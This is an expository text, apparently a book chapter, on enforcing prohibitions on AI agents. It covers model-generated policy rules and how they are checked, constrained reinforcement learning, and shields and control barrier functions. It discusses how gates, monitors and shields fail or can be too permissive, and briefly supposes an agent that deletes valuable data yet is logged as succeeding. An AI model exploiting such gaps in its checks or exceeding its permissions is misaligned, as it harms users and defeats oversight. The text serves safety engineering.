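- For a robot that handles household objects, it wrote rules for ten safety guidelines that the researchers had drawn up by hand. These stopped 95.56% of the risky cases, according to the results table. The text calls that figure "precision" and adds a "recall" of 70.96%. Recall normally means the share of risky cases caught, so the rules may have missed anything from 4% to 29% of them.
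- For a self-driving car, it wrote six rules from traffic laws without seeing any sample scenarios. They prevented the violation in five of eight scenarios, while hand-written rules prevented it in all eight.

Wang and colleagues examined the failures and found that some rules were too narrow and others too broad. When o1 had to protect critical configuration files, its rule might cover only the files and directories mentioned in the examples. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. An overly broad rule turned a vague guideline about pouring liquids safely into a ban on pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a houseplant. The hand-written rule for the same hazard instead listed the objects the robot may pour into.

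Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write rules for a customer-service agent in a simulated shop. They gave the model the shop's written policy, descriptions of the tools, one worked example, and a list of the database queries a rule could use. They then applied the generated rules to an agent based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and ran it on the benchmark's ordinary retail tasks. The agent complied with the policy every time and completed 42.11% of the tasks, the same results as with hand-written rules. The researchers concluded that language models can translate policies effectively, although the generated rules tended to include unnecessary checks.

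But the one pair of rules that Kamath and colleagues print for comparison differs importantly. Both rules govern a tool that retrieves a customer's personal details. The hand-written rule lets the agent retrieve details only for a customer it has already identified. The generated rule, as printed, requires only that the agent has found some customer by email address, so it would allow the agent to identify one customer and retrieve another's details. Kamath and colleagues judged both rules correct, and their test was unlikely to show the difference because customers in ordinary tasks ask about their own accounts. They had also built 17 adversarial retail tasks, but they report results for the generated rules only on the ordinary ones.

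*ActPlane* (2026) describes using a model to turn 607 natural-language rules into rules that an operating system can enforce. All 607 compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. Two other language-model agents cross-checked all the translations, and people reviewed a random sample of 100. Successful compilation shows only that the rules were well formed, because a rule that prohibits too much would also compile.

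### Templates and replay

In MetaAct, Zhao and colleagues limit the damage a model can do by having it choose from six rule templates and fill in the parameters from a fixed menu, instead of writing code. An ordinary program then compiles the result into a gate. One template requires one kind of action to come before another. In a ScienceWorld task, the agent has to select the thermometer before the object it will measure, and the wrong order can end the experiment immediately. The compiled rule makes the object unavailable until the agent has selected the thermometer. Other templates block pointless repetition or restrict a type of action to items relevant to the goal.

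The model works from logs of failed and successful runs instead of a written prohibition. Before a rule goes into use, a program replays the logs and checks what the rule would have blocked. The rule passes if it meets three conditions:

1. It blocks at least one action in at least 30% of the failed runs.
2. It blocks at most 15% of the actions that changed something, counted over the successful runs and the better-scoring failed ones.
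3. Its block rate over the successful runs alone is at most 10%.

If the rule fails, the model receives examples of what it got wrong and tries again, for up to three rounds. Because the gate is deterministic, testing a rule doesn't require running the agent again, whereas measuring the effect of a sentence in a prompt does.

The filter worked fairly well on runs the model had not seen. Harmful blocking, in which a rule stops correct actions, was 6.5% for accepted rules and 23.1% for rejected ones. The successful runs were essential evidence. In an early WebShop trial that showed the model only failures, its rule wrongly blocked 61.4% of successful runs.

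No person reviewed each rule, but Zhao and colleagues compared the generated rules with hand-written ones. In WebShop, the two sets gave the same result for all 1,307 test actions. In ScienceWorld, the generated rules about selecting objects never blocked an action that the hand-written ones allowed, but they failed to block about 19% of the actions that the hand-written ones blocked.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that MetaAct cannot constrain a failure that fits none of its templates. It produced accepted rules for only 10 of ScienceWorld's 30 task types. Adding a template for a common type of failure did not increase that number, so the templates were not the main obstacle. In 71% of rejections, the proposed rule blocked nothing in the failed runs. The model had diagnosed the failure in words but could not turn the diagnosis into a rule that applied to it.

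The method would also be a poor fit for "do not delete the user's data". It needs failed runs to learn from, so an agent would have to delete data first, at least in a simulation. And if an agent finished its task by deleting something valuable, the log might record a success, and replay would then classify a correct rule forbidding the deletion as harmful.

### A wrong rule, perfectly enforced

A monitor that checks each tool call against written specifications, such as the one in *Soteria* (2026), enforces a bad translation of a prohibition as reliably as a good one. As *ToolGuardian* (2026) puts it, "Determinism is not the same as correctness". A translation error can be hard to notice if the developer measures compliance with the same rule that the monitor enforces. The agent will then appear to comply perfectly, even when it does what the original sentence was meant to prevent.

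The developer therefore has to compare the rule with the sentence. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes coverage (every requirement in the text appears in the rules) from faithfulness (the text justifies every rule). To check coverage, a program can number the requirements and label each rule with the one it came from. To check faithfulness, a model that has not seen the original requirement can describe the rule in plain language, and the developer can compare that description with the original. For the generated shop rule, the description would be something like "find a customer by email before retrieving personal details". A careful reader might then ask whose details are meant.

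*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) measured how well back-translation catches errors. A model had turned 714 sentences into 1,148 access rules, with 31 known errors. Back-translation flagged 75 sentences for human review and caught 26 of the errors. This saves a lot of work, since a reviewer reads only about a tenth of the sentences, but it leaves five errors in place. If one of them is in a rule that protects irreplaceable data, that data could be lost.

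Back-translation can also miss an error when two models misread a sentence in the same way. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* acknowledges a related weakness in another of its checks, which compares the gate's verdicts with a model's own reading of the policy. This check measures consistency with that reading, which nobody has compared with an independent human specification. Ambiguous or context-dependent wording can also lead to incomplete or incorrect rules, according to *Executable Governance for AI* (2025). For example, comparing a rule with the original sentence cannot show whether the rule should cover overwriting if the sentence leaves unclear whether overwriting counts as deletion.

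Testing can find some of the remaining errors. *ToolGuardian* recommends testing every rule and running mutation tests, in which developers deliberately introduce mistakes to see whether their tests catch them. It also recommends scenarios written by independent authors, who are less likely to share the rule writer's assumptions.

### Should people or models write the rules?

The best argument for having people write the rules is that much of the work is making decisions before translation begins. Only someone who knows what the data is for can say whether a recoverable deletion is acceptable. People also have to decide which rule prevails when two conflict. Baracaldo gives the example of an agent that may not send email but must also alert an emergency contact if a user is in danger of self-harm. A model can fill such gaps with a plausible guess, and the developer may never learn that a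 decision was needed. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) adds that models can invent entities and attributes, and that few studies have validated the rules their systems generate.

The experiments support hand-written rules less strongly than they appear to. The hand-written driving rules that succeeded in all eight scenarios came from earlier work on the same scenarios, so their success is little evidence that such rules can handle unforeseen risks. Hand-written rules also did worse than generated ones in TextCraft, a crafting game, where Zhao and colleagues' agent succeeded in 62% of episodes with hand-written rules and 95% with generated ones.

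The main argument for generating rules is scale. The 607 translations in *ActPlane* took 34 minutes. At that speed, a company can have many narrow rules instead of one coarse ban, and it can regenerate them whenever the written policy changes. People who cannot write a formal language can also get a first draft this way, and the draft may reveal questions that the original sentence left open.

How much human review a generated rule needs should depend on how much harm its errors could do. If a rule only stops an agent from repeating a useless step, a false block makes the agent try again and a miss wastes some time, so automatic replay is probably enough. A single miss may be irreversible when the rule covers deletions, refunds or access to personal records. A person should approve every rule of this kind, and someone other than its author should try to break it before the agent goes into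 use.

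## Does constrained reinforcement learning make a constraint hard?

A developer can build a prohibition into the agent's training instead of a gate. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent learns to maximize reward while keeping a separate quantity, called the cost, below a limit. This does not make the constraint hard, because training only changes which actions the agent tends to propose. Researchers in this field still speak of enforcing constraints, and some call the constraints hard.

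### The constrained MDP

A constrained MDP is an ordinary MDP with a cost function c and a limit d. For example, the designer might assign a cost of 1 to every step in which a robot touches an obstacle and 0 to every other step. The agent's task is then to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r(π) = E_π[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] and J_c(π) = E_π[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)].

E_π is the average over all episodes that the policy π might produce, where an episode is one run of the task. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less.

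The standard reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and one chapter covers a queue at a server. A limit on the average suits problems like these because one slow response does little harm if most are fast.

According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), Altman showed that a finite constrained MDP has an optimal policy that does not depend on the time step, though it may have to choose actions at random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example in which an agent can stay where it is or make a move that earns a reward but counts against the constraint. If 80% of episodes start where the agent has this choice, the best policy makes the move a quarter of the time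 because the limit allows no more, whereas a gate would have to either allow the move or block it.

### How the multiplier turns a limit into a penalty

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise a single reward. The Lagrangian method therefore combines reward and cost into one number, r − λc, in which the multiplier λ sets the price of a unit of cost. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the algorithm estimates the average cost J_c.
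2. The algorithm changes the multiplier to λ + α(J_c − d), or to zero if the result is negative. The step size α determines how quickly it reacts.
3. The agent trains on the effective reward r − λc.

Suppose the limit is 25, α is 0.05 and λ starts at 0. If the agent's average cost is 45, λ rises to 1, so each unit of cost now cancels a unit of reward. If the cost is still 35 in the next round, λ rises to 1.5. If the cost then drops to 15, λ falls back to 1. The method therefore steers the agent's average cost towards the limit, but weakens the penalty for violations once the average is below it.

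A fixed penalty would be simpler, but the right value is hard to guess. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe area. With a penalty of 1, the robot violated this constraint heavily, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. Even the ideal fixed penalty may not enforce the limit. In the example of the agent that can stay or move, the ideal penalty exactly cancels the reward for moving, so always moving scores as well as never moving, although it breaks the limit.

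### Constrained Policy Optimization and violations during training

At best, the Lagrangian method guarantees that the final policy will comply. Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to make every policy during training comply too, at least approximately. At each update, CPO uses data from the current policy to estimate the reward and constraint cost of nearby policies, then picks the one with the highest estimated reward among those within the limit. It also computes the multiplier from scratch each time, so the multiplier cannot lag behind the agent's behavior. If no nearby policy meets the limit, CPO uses that update only to reduce the constraint cost.

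Achiam and colleagues proved that the cost after an update is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

Here δ limits how far the policy can change in one update, and ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new choice of actions changes the expected future cost. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the policy could exceed the limit by up to 1,400 times ε. If the limit is 25 and ε is only 0.1, the policy could exceed the limit by 140. The theorem therefore bounds the violation but does not rule it out. Tangri and Calliess (2026) add in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that such bounds leave out the error in estimating costs from a sample of episodes. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) notes that these errors force CPO to take extra steps to recover from violations, and that these steps do not always work well.

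CPO nevertheless improved on the Lagrangian method in the original experiments. It brought the cost almost directly to the limit, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot it. In one case, the four-legged robot trained with the Lagrangian method roughly complied until it learned to run, and its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could increase.

Neither method prevents violations during training, because an agent that learns by trial and error usually has to take an action to find out that it violates a constraint. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, assume that training takes place in a simulation or another controlled setting where violations do no damage. That is reasonable for a robot with a good simulator, but an assistant should not learn about transfer limits by making transfers from a real bank account.

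### A limit on the average permits catastrophes

Suppose that wiping a customer's database has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.01 per episode, without discounting. A policy that wipes the database in one of every 100 episodes has an expected cost of 0.01, so it complies. Over 10,000 episodes, it will wipe the database about 100 times without violating the constraint.

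The optimal policy may well use the whole allowance. If the agent can finish sooner by risking the database, it gains reward by taking the risk as often as the limit permits. Wagner and colleagues found a similar effect when they raised the cost limit from 0 to 15 for existing methods. On the easier tasks, the agents became much less safe without earning substantially more reward.

A lower limit reduces the number of catastrophes, but testing whether a policy meets the limit quickly becomes impractical. Keeping the chance of any catastrophe in 10,000 episodes to 1% requires a limit of about one in a million per episode. Confirming with 95% confidence that a policy meets this limit takes about three million test episodes without a catastrophe.

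Discounting can weaken the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a catastrophe at step 500 adds only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, to the expected cost. A policy that caused one at that step in every episode would still comply with a limit of 0.01.

### Chance constraints, almost-sure constraints and a limit of zero

A *chance constraint* limits the probability that an episode's total cost C exceeds some level ℓ, written P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε. When costs accumulate, it is stricter than a limit on the average, because the average can be acceptable even if a few episodes are terrible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that if a catastrophe can happen only once per episode, its expected undiscounted cost equals its probability. The limit of 0.01 in the database example was therefore already a chance constraint.

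Chance constraints are also hard to train on, because rare violations give the algorithm few examples to learn from. Tangri and Calliess use the mean and variance of the cost to bound the probability of a violation. If the cost may exceed 25 at most 1% of the time, their condition requires a policy with an average cost of 15 to have a standard deviation of about 1 or less. This is conservative, since many policies with a larger spread would also comply. Of the methods they tested, only theirs reliably met the chance constraint in all three environments, but they acknowledge that none of its updates guarantees compliance.

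An *almost-sure constraint* requires the total cost to stay within the limit with probability one. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares it with an expected-cost limit in a toy problem. Each step to the left brings one unit of reward and one of damage, and a step to the right ends the gains. Under an almost-sure limit of 5, the optimal policy steps left exactly five times. Under an expected limit of 5, it steps left with probability 5/6 each time, so the damage averages 5 but exceeds 5 in about a third of episodes.

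An agent can respect an almost-sure limit only if it knows how much of its allowance remains. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds the remaining allowance to the state, much as the payments assistant's state has to include each payee's running total.

A designer can prohibit something outright by setting the limit to zero. Wagner and colleagues point out that costs are never negative, so the average cost can be zero only if violations have probability zero. A constrained MDP can therefore express a prohibition exactly, but it is hard to find a policy that satisfies it. With a limit of zero, the Lagrangian multiplier can only rise during training. The agent may remain unsafe if the multiplier starts too low, or never learn the task if it starts too high.

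### The violations that remain after training

Wagner and colleagues compared their method, SB-TRPO, with ten others at a cost limit of zero. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest available cost reduction, which leaves room to improve at the task. They used seven simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark, and trained each method five times for 20 million steps. They measured the share of episodes with no violation, and the average reward when counting violating episodes as zero.

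The table gives results for six methods on two tasks. In Point Goal, a simple robot must reach targets among hazards, and in Hopper Velocity, a one-legged robot must move forward without exceeding a speed limit.

| Method | Point Goal: episodes with a violation | Point Goal: reward | Hopper Velocity: episodes with a violation | Hopper Velocity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 32% | 1.6 | 0% | 860 |
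| PPO-Lagrangian | 53% | 1.3 | 42% | 510 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 21% | 0.09 | 40% | 72 |
| CPO | 14% | −1.3 | 0% | 880 |
| C-TRPO, a later variant of CPO | 12% | −2.2 | 0% | 4.2 |
| CUP | 85% | 0.95 | 28% | 1,000 |

SB-TRPO and CPO learned to obey the speed limit and still performed well. But in Point Goal, none of the 11 methods got its violation rate below 12%, and every method with a rate below 20% earned a negative reward. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to rare cost signals and noisy estimates. They recommend pairing their method with safeguards at deployment.

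Most comparisons use a less demanding standard. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten training runs each. They call a policy safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. In tasks where each collision adds 1 to the cost, a robot that meets this standard could still hit something in every episode. The Lagrangian method was safe in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and level, but it failed to reach high rewards. The Sauté approach aims to satisfy the constraint with probability one, but it kept the average cost below 25 in only 6 combinations, compared with 3 for an agent trained without any constraint.

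*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Lagrangian method as still the usual approach to constrained MDPs, and researchers still use it as a baseline. The default limit in *SGPC* (2026) is again 25, and the stricter tests use 15 and 5. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most of the algorithms it tested struggle to find a consistently safe policy because training oscillates near the limit.

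### The cost function has to be right

Even a policy with zero cost avoids only what the cost function measures. In one of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, a robot pushes a block to a goal among hazards. Contact between the robot and a hazard adds to the cost, but the block can pass through hazards without adding to it. If the block were fragile cargo, a policy that destroyed it every time could still have zero cost. A gate's rules can also fail to cover the harm.

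The problem is greater for language models, because no simple sensor measures whether a response is harmful. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between responses. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, Safe RLHF trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness. It then uses a Lagrange multiplier to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. The constraint therefore depends on the accuracy of the cost model, which can score a response wrongly.

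*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) presents the limit on average cost as a relaxation of the original aim of keeping the cost of the model's outputs within a threshold. It also allows harmless responses to have negative costs, which can offset the costs of harmful ones. With a limit of zero, nine responses that cost −1 each would offset one that costs 9. A limit of zero therefore does not prohibit harmful responses, although it did act as a prohibition for the robots.

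Later work tries to strengthen the guarantee or reduce the training needed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint, and proposes a high-confidence version. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost during text generation. Neither approach puts a check between a proposed tool call and its execution.

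### Training alongside a gate

If a gate blocks the forbidden actions, constrained training no longer has to guarantee that they never happen, and it can do several things a gate cannot.

Constrained reinforcement learning can handle requirements that make sense only as averages. For example, a gate cannot stop customers from waiting too long, but training can reduce the average wait. Altman studied similar problems. Battery use and wear on a robot's joints also fit, since a little more on one day is acceptable if the average stays low.

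The gate can also make training safer. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent trained behind a safety filter eventually performs as well as one trained directly under hard constraints. It also reports that, in practice, even approximate filters can greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training if they do not block too much.

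Finally, a developer could use constrained reinforcement learning to limit the gate's refusals to an average of, say, two per session, so that the payments assistant learns to check a payee's total before proposing a transfer. If the assistant exceeds that limit, it wastes time on blocked calls, but the gate still blocks every transfer above the cap.

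## How does a shield keep a learning agent within a constraint?

A shield has to intervene while the agent still has a safe way to continue, because refusing a command does not stop a moving vehicle. If the shield's model of the environment is correct, the agent can learn by trial and error without ever violating the constraint, which constrained reinforcement learning cannot guarantee.

### Braking before a wall

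Suppose a vehicle is heading for a wall. At each step, the agent raises the speed by 1, lowers it by 1 or holds it, and the vehicle then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. The top speed is 4, and the vehicle crashes if its distance from the wall falls to zero. It is now 7 cells from the wall at speed 3.

If the agent speeds up, the vehicle moves 4 cells and ends up 3 cells from the wall at speed 4. It has not crashed, so a gate that checks only the next state allows the action. But braking can lower the speed only to 3 in the following step, and the vehicle then travels the remaining 3 cells into the wall. A shield therefore blocks the action. Holding speed is still safe because it leaves the vehicle 4 cells away at speed 3, and from there it can slow to 2, 1 and 0 and stop one cell short of the wall.

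In this example, a formula can replace the search. Under full braking from speed v, the vehicle travels another v(v − 1)/2 cells, so it needs at least one more cell than that. Most environments have no such formula, so the designer needs a general method.

### How to compute a shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a shield from a rule and a simplified model of the environment. They write the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds time operators to ordinary logic, such as G ("at every step") and X ("at the next step"). The vehicle's rule is G(distance > 0).

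Their own example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the inflow valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. One part of the rule reads

G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close).

Whenever the valve closes, it must stay closed for two more one-second steps. The whole rule has to be a safety property, and a standard procedure then turns it into an automaton that tracks whether a run still complies.

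The model covers only what matters for the rule. For the tank, it includes an inflow of 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, no inflow while it is closed, and an outflow of 0 to 1 litre per second. It leaves out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, because the agent will learn that. The model must be conservative, meaning it must include everything the real tank can do, though it may also include things the real tank never does.

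The method then combines the automaton and the model into a game. One player represents the environment and picks any observation the model permits. The other picks the agent's action and loses if the rule is ever broken. The *winning region* is the set of states from which this second player can keep to the rule forever, whatever the environment does. To find it, the algorithm starts with every state that does not violate the rule. It then deletes each state in which every action could lead outside the remaining set, and repeats this until no such state is left.

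For the vehicle, this takes three rounds. The table lists the distances that the algorithm deletes at each speed.

| Speed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Shortest safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | – | – | 2 |
| 3 | 1–2 | 3 | – | 4 |
| 4 | 1–3 | 4–5 | 6 | 7 |

In each winning state, the shield allows the actions that are certain to lead to another winning state. At 7 cells and speed 3, these are holding speed and braking. If the agent holds its speed, the shield then allows only braking until the vehicle stops one cell from the wall, where it must stay forever because it cannot reverse. This satisfies the rule, which does not require the vehicle to reach a destination.

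The game for the water tank has 602 states. Its shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. An open valve must stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres, which would raise the level from 93 litres to 99. When the tank is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve may open again.

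Alshiekh and colleagues prove that these shields are correct and interfere as little as possible. They are correct because every winning state has at least one allowed action, so an agent that starts in the winning region never has to leave it. They interfere as little as possible in the sense that they block an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, it would create a risk of violation that no later behavior could remove. To make a shield block less without changing the rule, a designer therefore needs a more precise model.

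### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A *preemptive* shield removes unsafe actions from the agent's options before the agent chooses, a technique also known as action masking. The learning algorithm can treat the result as an ordinary MDP with fewer actions. At 7 cells and speed 3, the agent would not have the option to speed up.

A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. This works even with a fixed policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one.

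When a shield replaces an agent's action, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from the blocked one. The designer can penalize the blocked action, which teaches the agent to avoid it but does not guarantee that it will. The designer can instead credit the blocked action with the reward that its replacement earned, but then the agent has no reason to stop proposing it. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that, with either approach, the shield has to stay in place after training.

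Shielding does not prevent learning algorithms from converging, provided that the agent's input includes the shield's state whenever that state affects which actions are allowed. For the tank, the input must include the time since the valve last moved. Otherwise, the shield could allow different actions at the same water level for no reason the agent could detect.

### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five simulated tasks.

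| Task | What the shield prevents | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot visiting regions of a 9×9 grid in order | Hitting walls, or staying on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 seconds | Only unshielded agents incurred penalties for violations |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | Hitting walls or the opponent | 0.6 seconds | Only unshielded agents incurred penalties; a shielded agent that ranked three actions found the best path |
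| Car driving around a block | Hitting walls | 2 seconds | The unshielded car was still crashing at the end, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster |
| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | Running out of oxygen, or surfacing too early without any rescued divers | Not reported | No violations, with unchanged performance |
| Hot-water tank | Overflowing, running dry or switching the valve too soon | Under 1 second | All agents learned an optimal policy, but shielded ones took much less time |

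The shields were quick to compute because their models were tiny compared with the tasks. The car's shield, for example, tracked only which sides of the car were less than 60 pixels from a wall. The shields also had very good information. The grid models were exact, and in *Seaquest* the shield read the simulator's internal state while the agent had only the screen image. The results therefore show that, with a correct model, shielding need not slow learning and often speeds it up, but the experiments did not test shields with incorrect models.

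### When some risk is unavoidable

A strict shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. If every action carries a small risk, there is no winning region and the method fails. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, instead aimed to satisfy the rule with high probability. For each action, their method computes the probability p of a violation within a fixed number of steps, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows the action if

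δ · p ≤ p*,

where p* is the risk of the safest available action and δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, if the safest action has a 2% risk, the agent may choose any action with a risk of up to 4%. The safest action is always allowed, so the agent never runs out of options. In tests on the arcade game PAC-MAN and on simulated service robots, the shielded agents needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes to learn.

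But shields of this kind limit only the risk of each action. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that they guarantee no bound on the total probability of a violation. In their example, an agent makes two decisions and then faces an unavoidable 10% risk of disaster. At each decision, it can take an additional 10% risk, say to save time. Its total risk is 10% if it takes neither, 19% if it takes one and 27.1% if it takes both.

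Suppose the designer wants the total risk to stay below 20%, so the agent may take either option but not both. Each option raises the future risk from 10% to 19%. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows both options, and the total risk reaches 27.1%. With δ = 0.6, it blocks both. No value of δ makes the shield allow just one, because whether the second option is acceptable depends on whether the agent took the first. The shield needs a record of the risks already taken, just as a gate on transfers needs the day's running total.

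### Why a probabilistic shield cannot be both safe and fully permissive

Keeping a record does not fully solve the problem. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and avoid interfering with any compliant agent.

Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms. In each room, it can act safely or take an action that is certain to cause a crash, and the overall probability of a crash must not exceed 50%. A policy that crashes only in the left room or only in the right room complies, but one that crashes in both rooms does not.

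Suppose the robot is in the left room and proposes the action that causes a crash. If the shield allows this action, it must block the corresponding action in the right room to stop a policy that crashes in both rooms. But that also interferes with the compliant policy that crashes only in the right room. If the shield blocks the action in the left room, it interferes with the compliant policy that crashes only there. The correct decision depends on what the robot would have done in the room it never entered, which a shield cannot observe. Some secrecy rules are unenforceable for a similar reason. The conflict disappears if the limit is zero, because any policy that could crash then breaks the rule, so a strict shield can be both safe and maximally permissive.

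Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. An *optimistic* shield assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every path it did not take. It never blocks a compliant policy, but it can let the total risk exceed the limit. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about those paths. It is safe, but in the experiments it allowed no more than a strict shield would.

Their more useful design allocates the permitted risk in advance, for instance by allowing the crash in the left room only. It starts from a strict shield and goes through recorded choices one at a time, permitting each only if the worst policy the enlarged shield would allow still stays within the limit. The order matters, because permitting a useless risk early can leave too little of the permitted risk for a useful one. The shield can also collect these choices while the agent operates, but it may update only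 between episodes. Updating after every step would void the guarantee, even though each successive shield is safe on its own.

In a power-management task, an agent trained without regard to safety had a 47.9% chance of reaching a forbidden state. Heck and colleagues set a limit of 1%. A variant of the older probabilistic shield allowed every action, so the risk stayed at 47.9%. The new shield, built from recorded choices, reduced the risk to 1.0% and allowed 79.2% of the agent's actions, slightly more than the 77.1% allowed by a strict shield. The gain over the strict shield was larger in a drone-delivery task with a limit of 20%, where the new shield allowed 65.6% of actions and the strict one allowed 20.7%. The guarantee assumes that the designer knows every transition probability. The largest environment tested had about 87,000 states.

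### Computing the shield while the agent runs

The number of situations a shield must analyse grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) avoided most of this work by analysing only the situations the agent is about to reach. In the two-player version of *Snake* they used, a snake can turn only at crossings. While the agent's snake moves along a corridor, the shield computes the risk of each turn at the next crossing, accounting for everything the other snake might do in the meantime.

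Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. Looking 20 steps ahead took under a second on average but about three seconds in the worst case, and near 30 steps the average exceeded ten seconds. Könighofer and colleagues give no upper bound on the computing time, so they recommend the method only where the agent can wait, which rules out the vehicle heading for the wall.

A shield with a limited lookahead can also miss a danger. If the vehicle is 10 cells from the wall at speed 4 and holds its speed for one step, it will crash on the fourth step even if it brakes fully from the second step onwards. A shield that looks only three steps ahead would allow the vehicle to hold its speed.

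The *Snake* experiments also tested whether agents learn the rule from their shield. Könighofer and colleagues trained one agent without a shield and three behind one. Two of the three also received a penalty for each blocked action. In 1,000 games without a shield, the first agent won 870, while the others won between 698 and 776 and caused more collisions. With a shield, all four won between 906 and 925 games and never lost through a collision. An agent trained behind a shield can therefore be more dangerous when the shield is removed than an agent trained without one. The penalties helped, but the agents that received them still did worse without a shield than the first agent. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that a penalty for an action that might lead to a collision later is harder to learn from than the collision itself.

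*Parametric* shields are designed for rules that change during operation. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, consider a robot that discovers obstacles as it explores. They compute one shield in advance for each possible obstacle. When several obstacles come into range, the robot may take only actions that all the relevant shields allow. The only way to avoid one obstacle might lead into another, so the algorithm also deletes states with no remaining action. Preparing the shields took a few minutes. Each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a shield from scratch.

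### Continuous control

Accelerations and steering angles can take any value within a range, so a shield cannot check them one by one. Corsi and colleagues divide the range of states into a grid and select a finite set of control values. For each cell and control value, their model includes every cell the robot could reach from anywhere in that cell, under any disturbance within assumed bounds. The algorithm can then delete unsafe cells as before. With a finer grid, the shield blocks fewer safe actions, but the analysis takes longer.

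Control engineers often use a *control barrier function* instead. This is a function h of the state that is positive inside a safe region and zero at its boundary. The enforcer accepts a control value u only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under u, and α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so the system cannot cross it.

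For example, suppose a vehicle is 7 metres from a wall, travels at 3 metres per second and can brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. A suitable function is h = d − v²/2, where d is the distance to the wall, v is the speed and v²/2 is the stopping distance. Here h is 7 − 4.5 = 2.5 metres. With α = 2 per second, h may fall at no more than 2 × 2.5 = 5 metres per second. Under an acceleration u, h falls at v(1 + u) = 3(1 + u) metres per second. If the agent proposes u = 1, h would fall at 6 metres per second, which is too fast. The largest acceleration that meets the condition is about 0.67 metres per second squared.

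The enforcer can then apply 0.67 in place of 1. This is *action projection*, which replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. In general, that is the u′ that minimises ‖u′ − u‖² while meeting the condition on h. This h works because when it reaches zero, the condition requires full braking, which the vehicle can always do. With h = d, the vehicle could reach a point where no available braking force was strong enough to meet the condition. For complicated machines, finding a suitable function can be the hardest part.

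Corsi and colleagues also replace an unsafe control value with the nearest safe one, but they note that this might not be best in the long run. A small correction may keep a robot close to an obstacle that a larger one would have taken it around. Choosing the best replacement is still an open problem.

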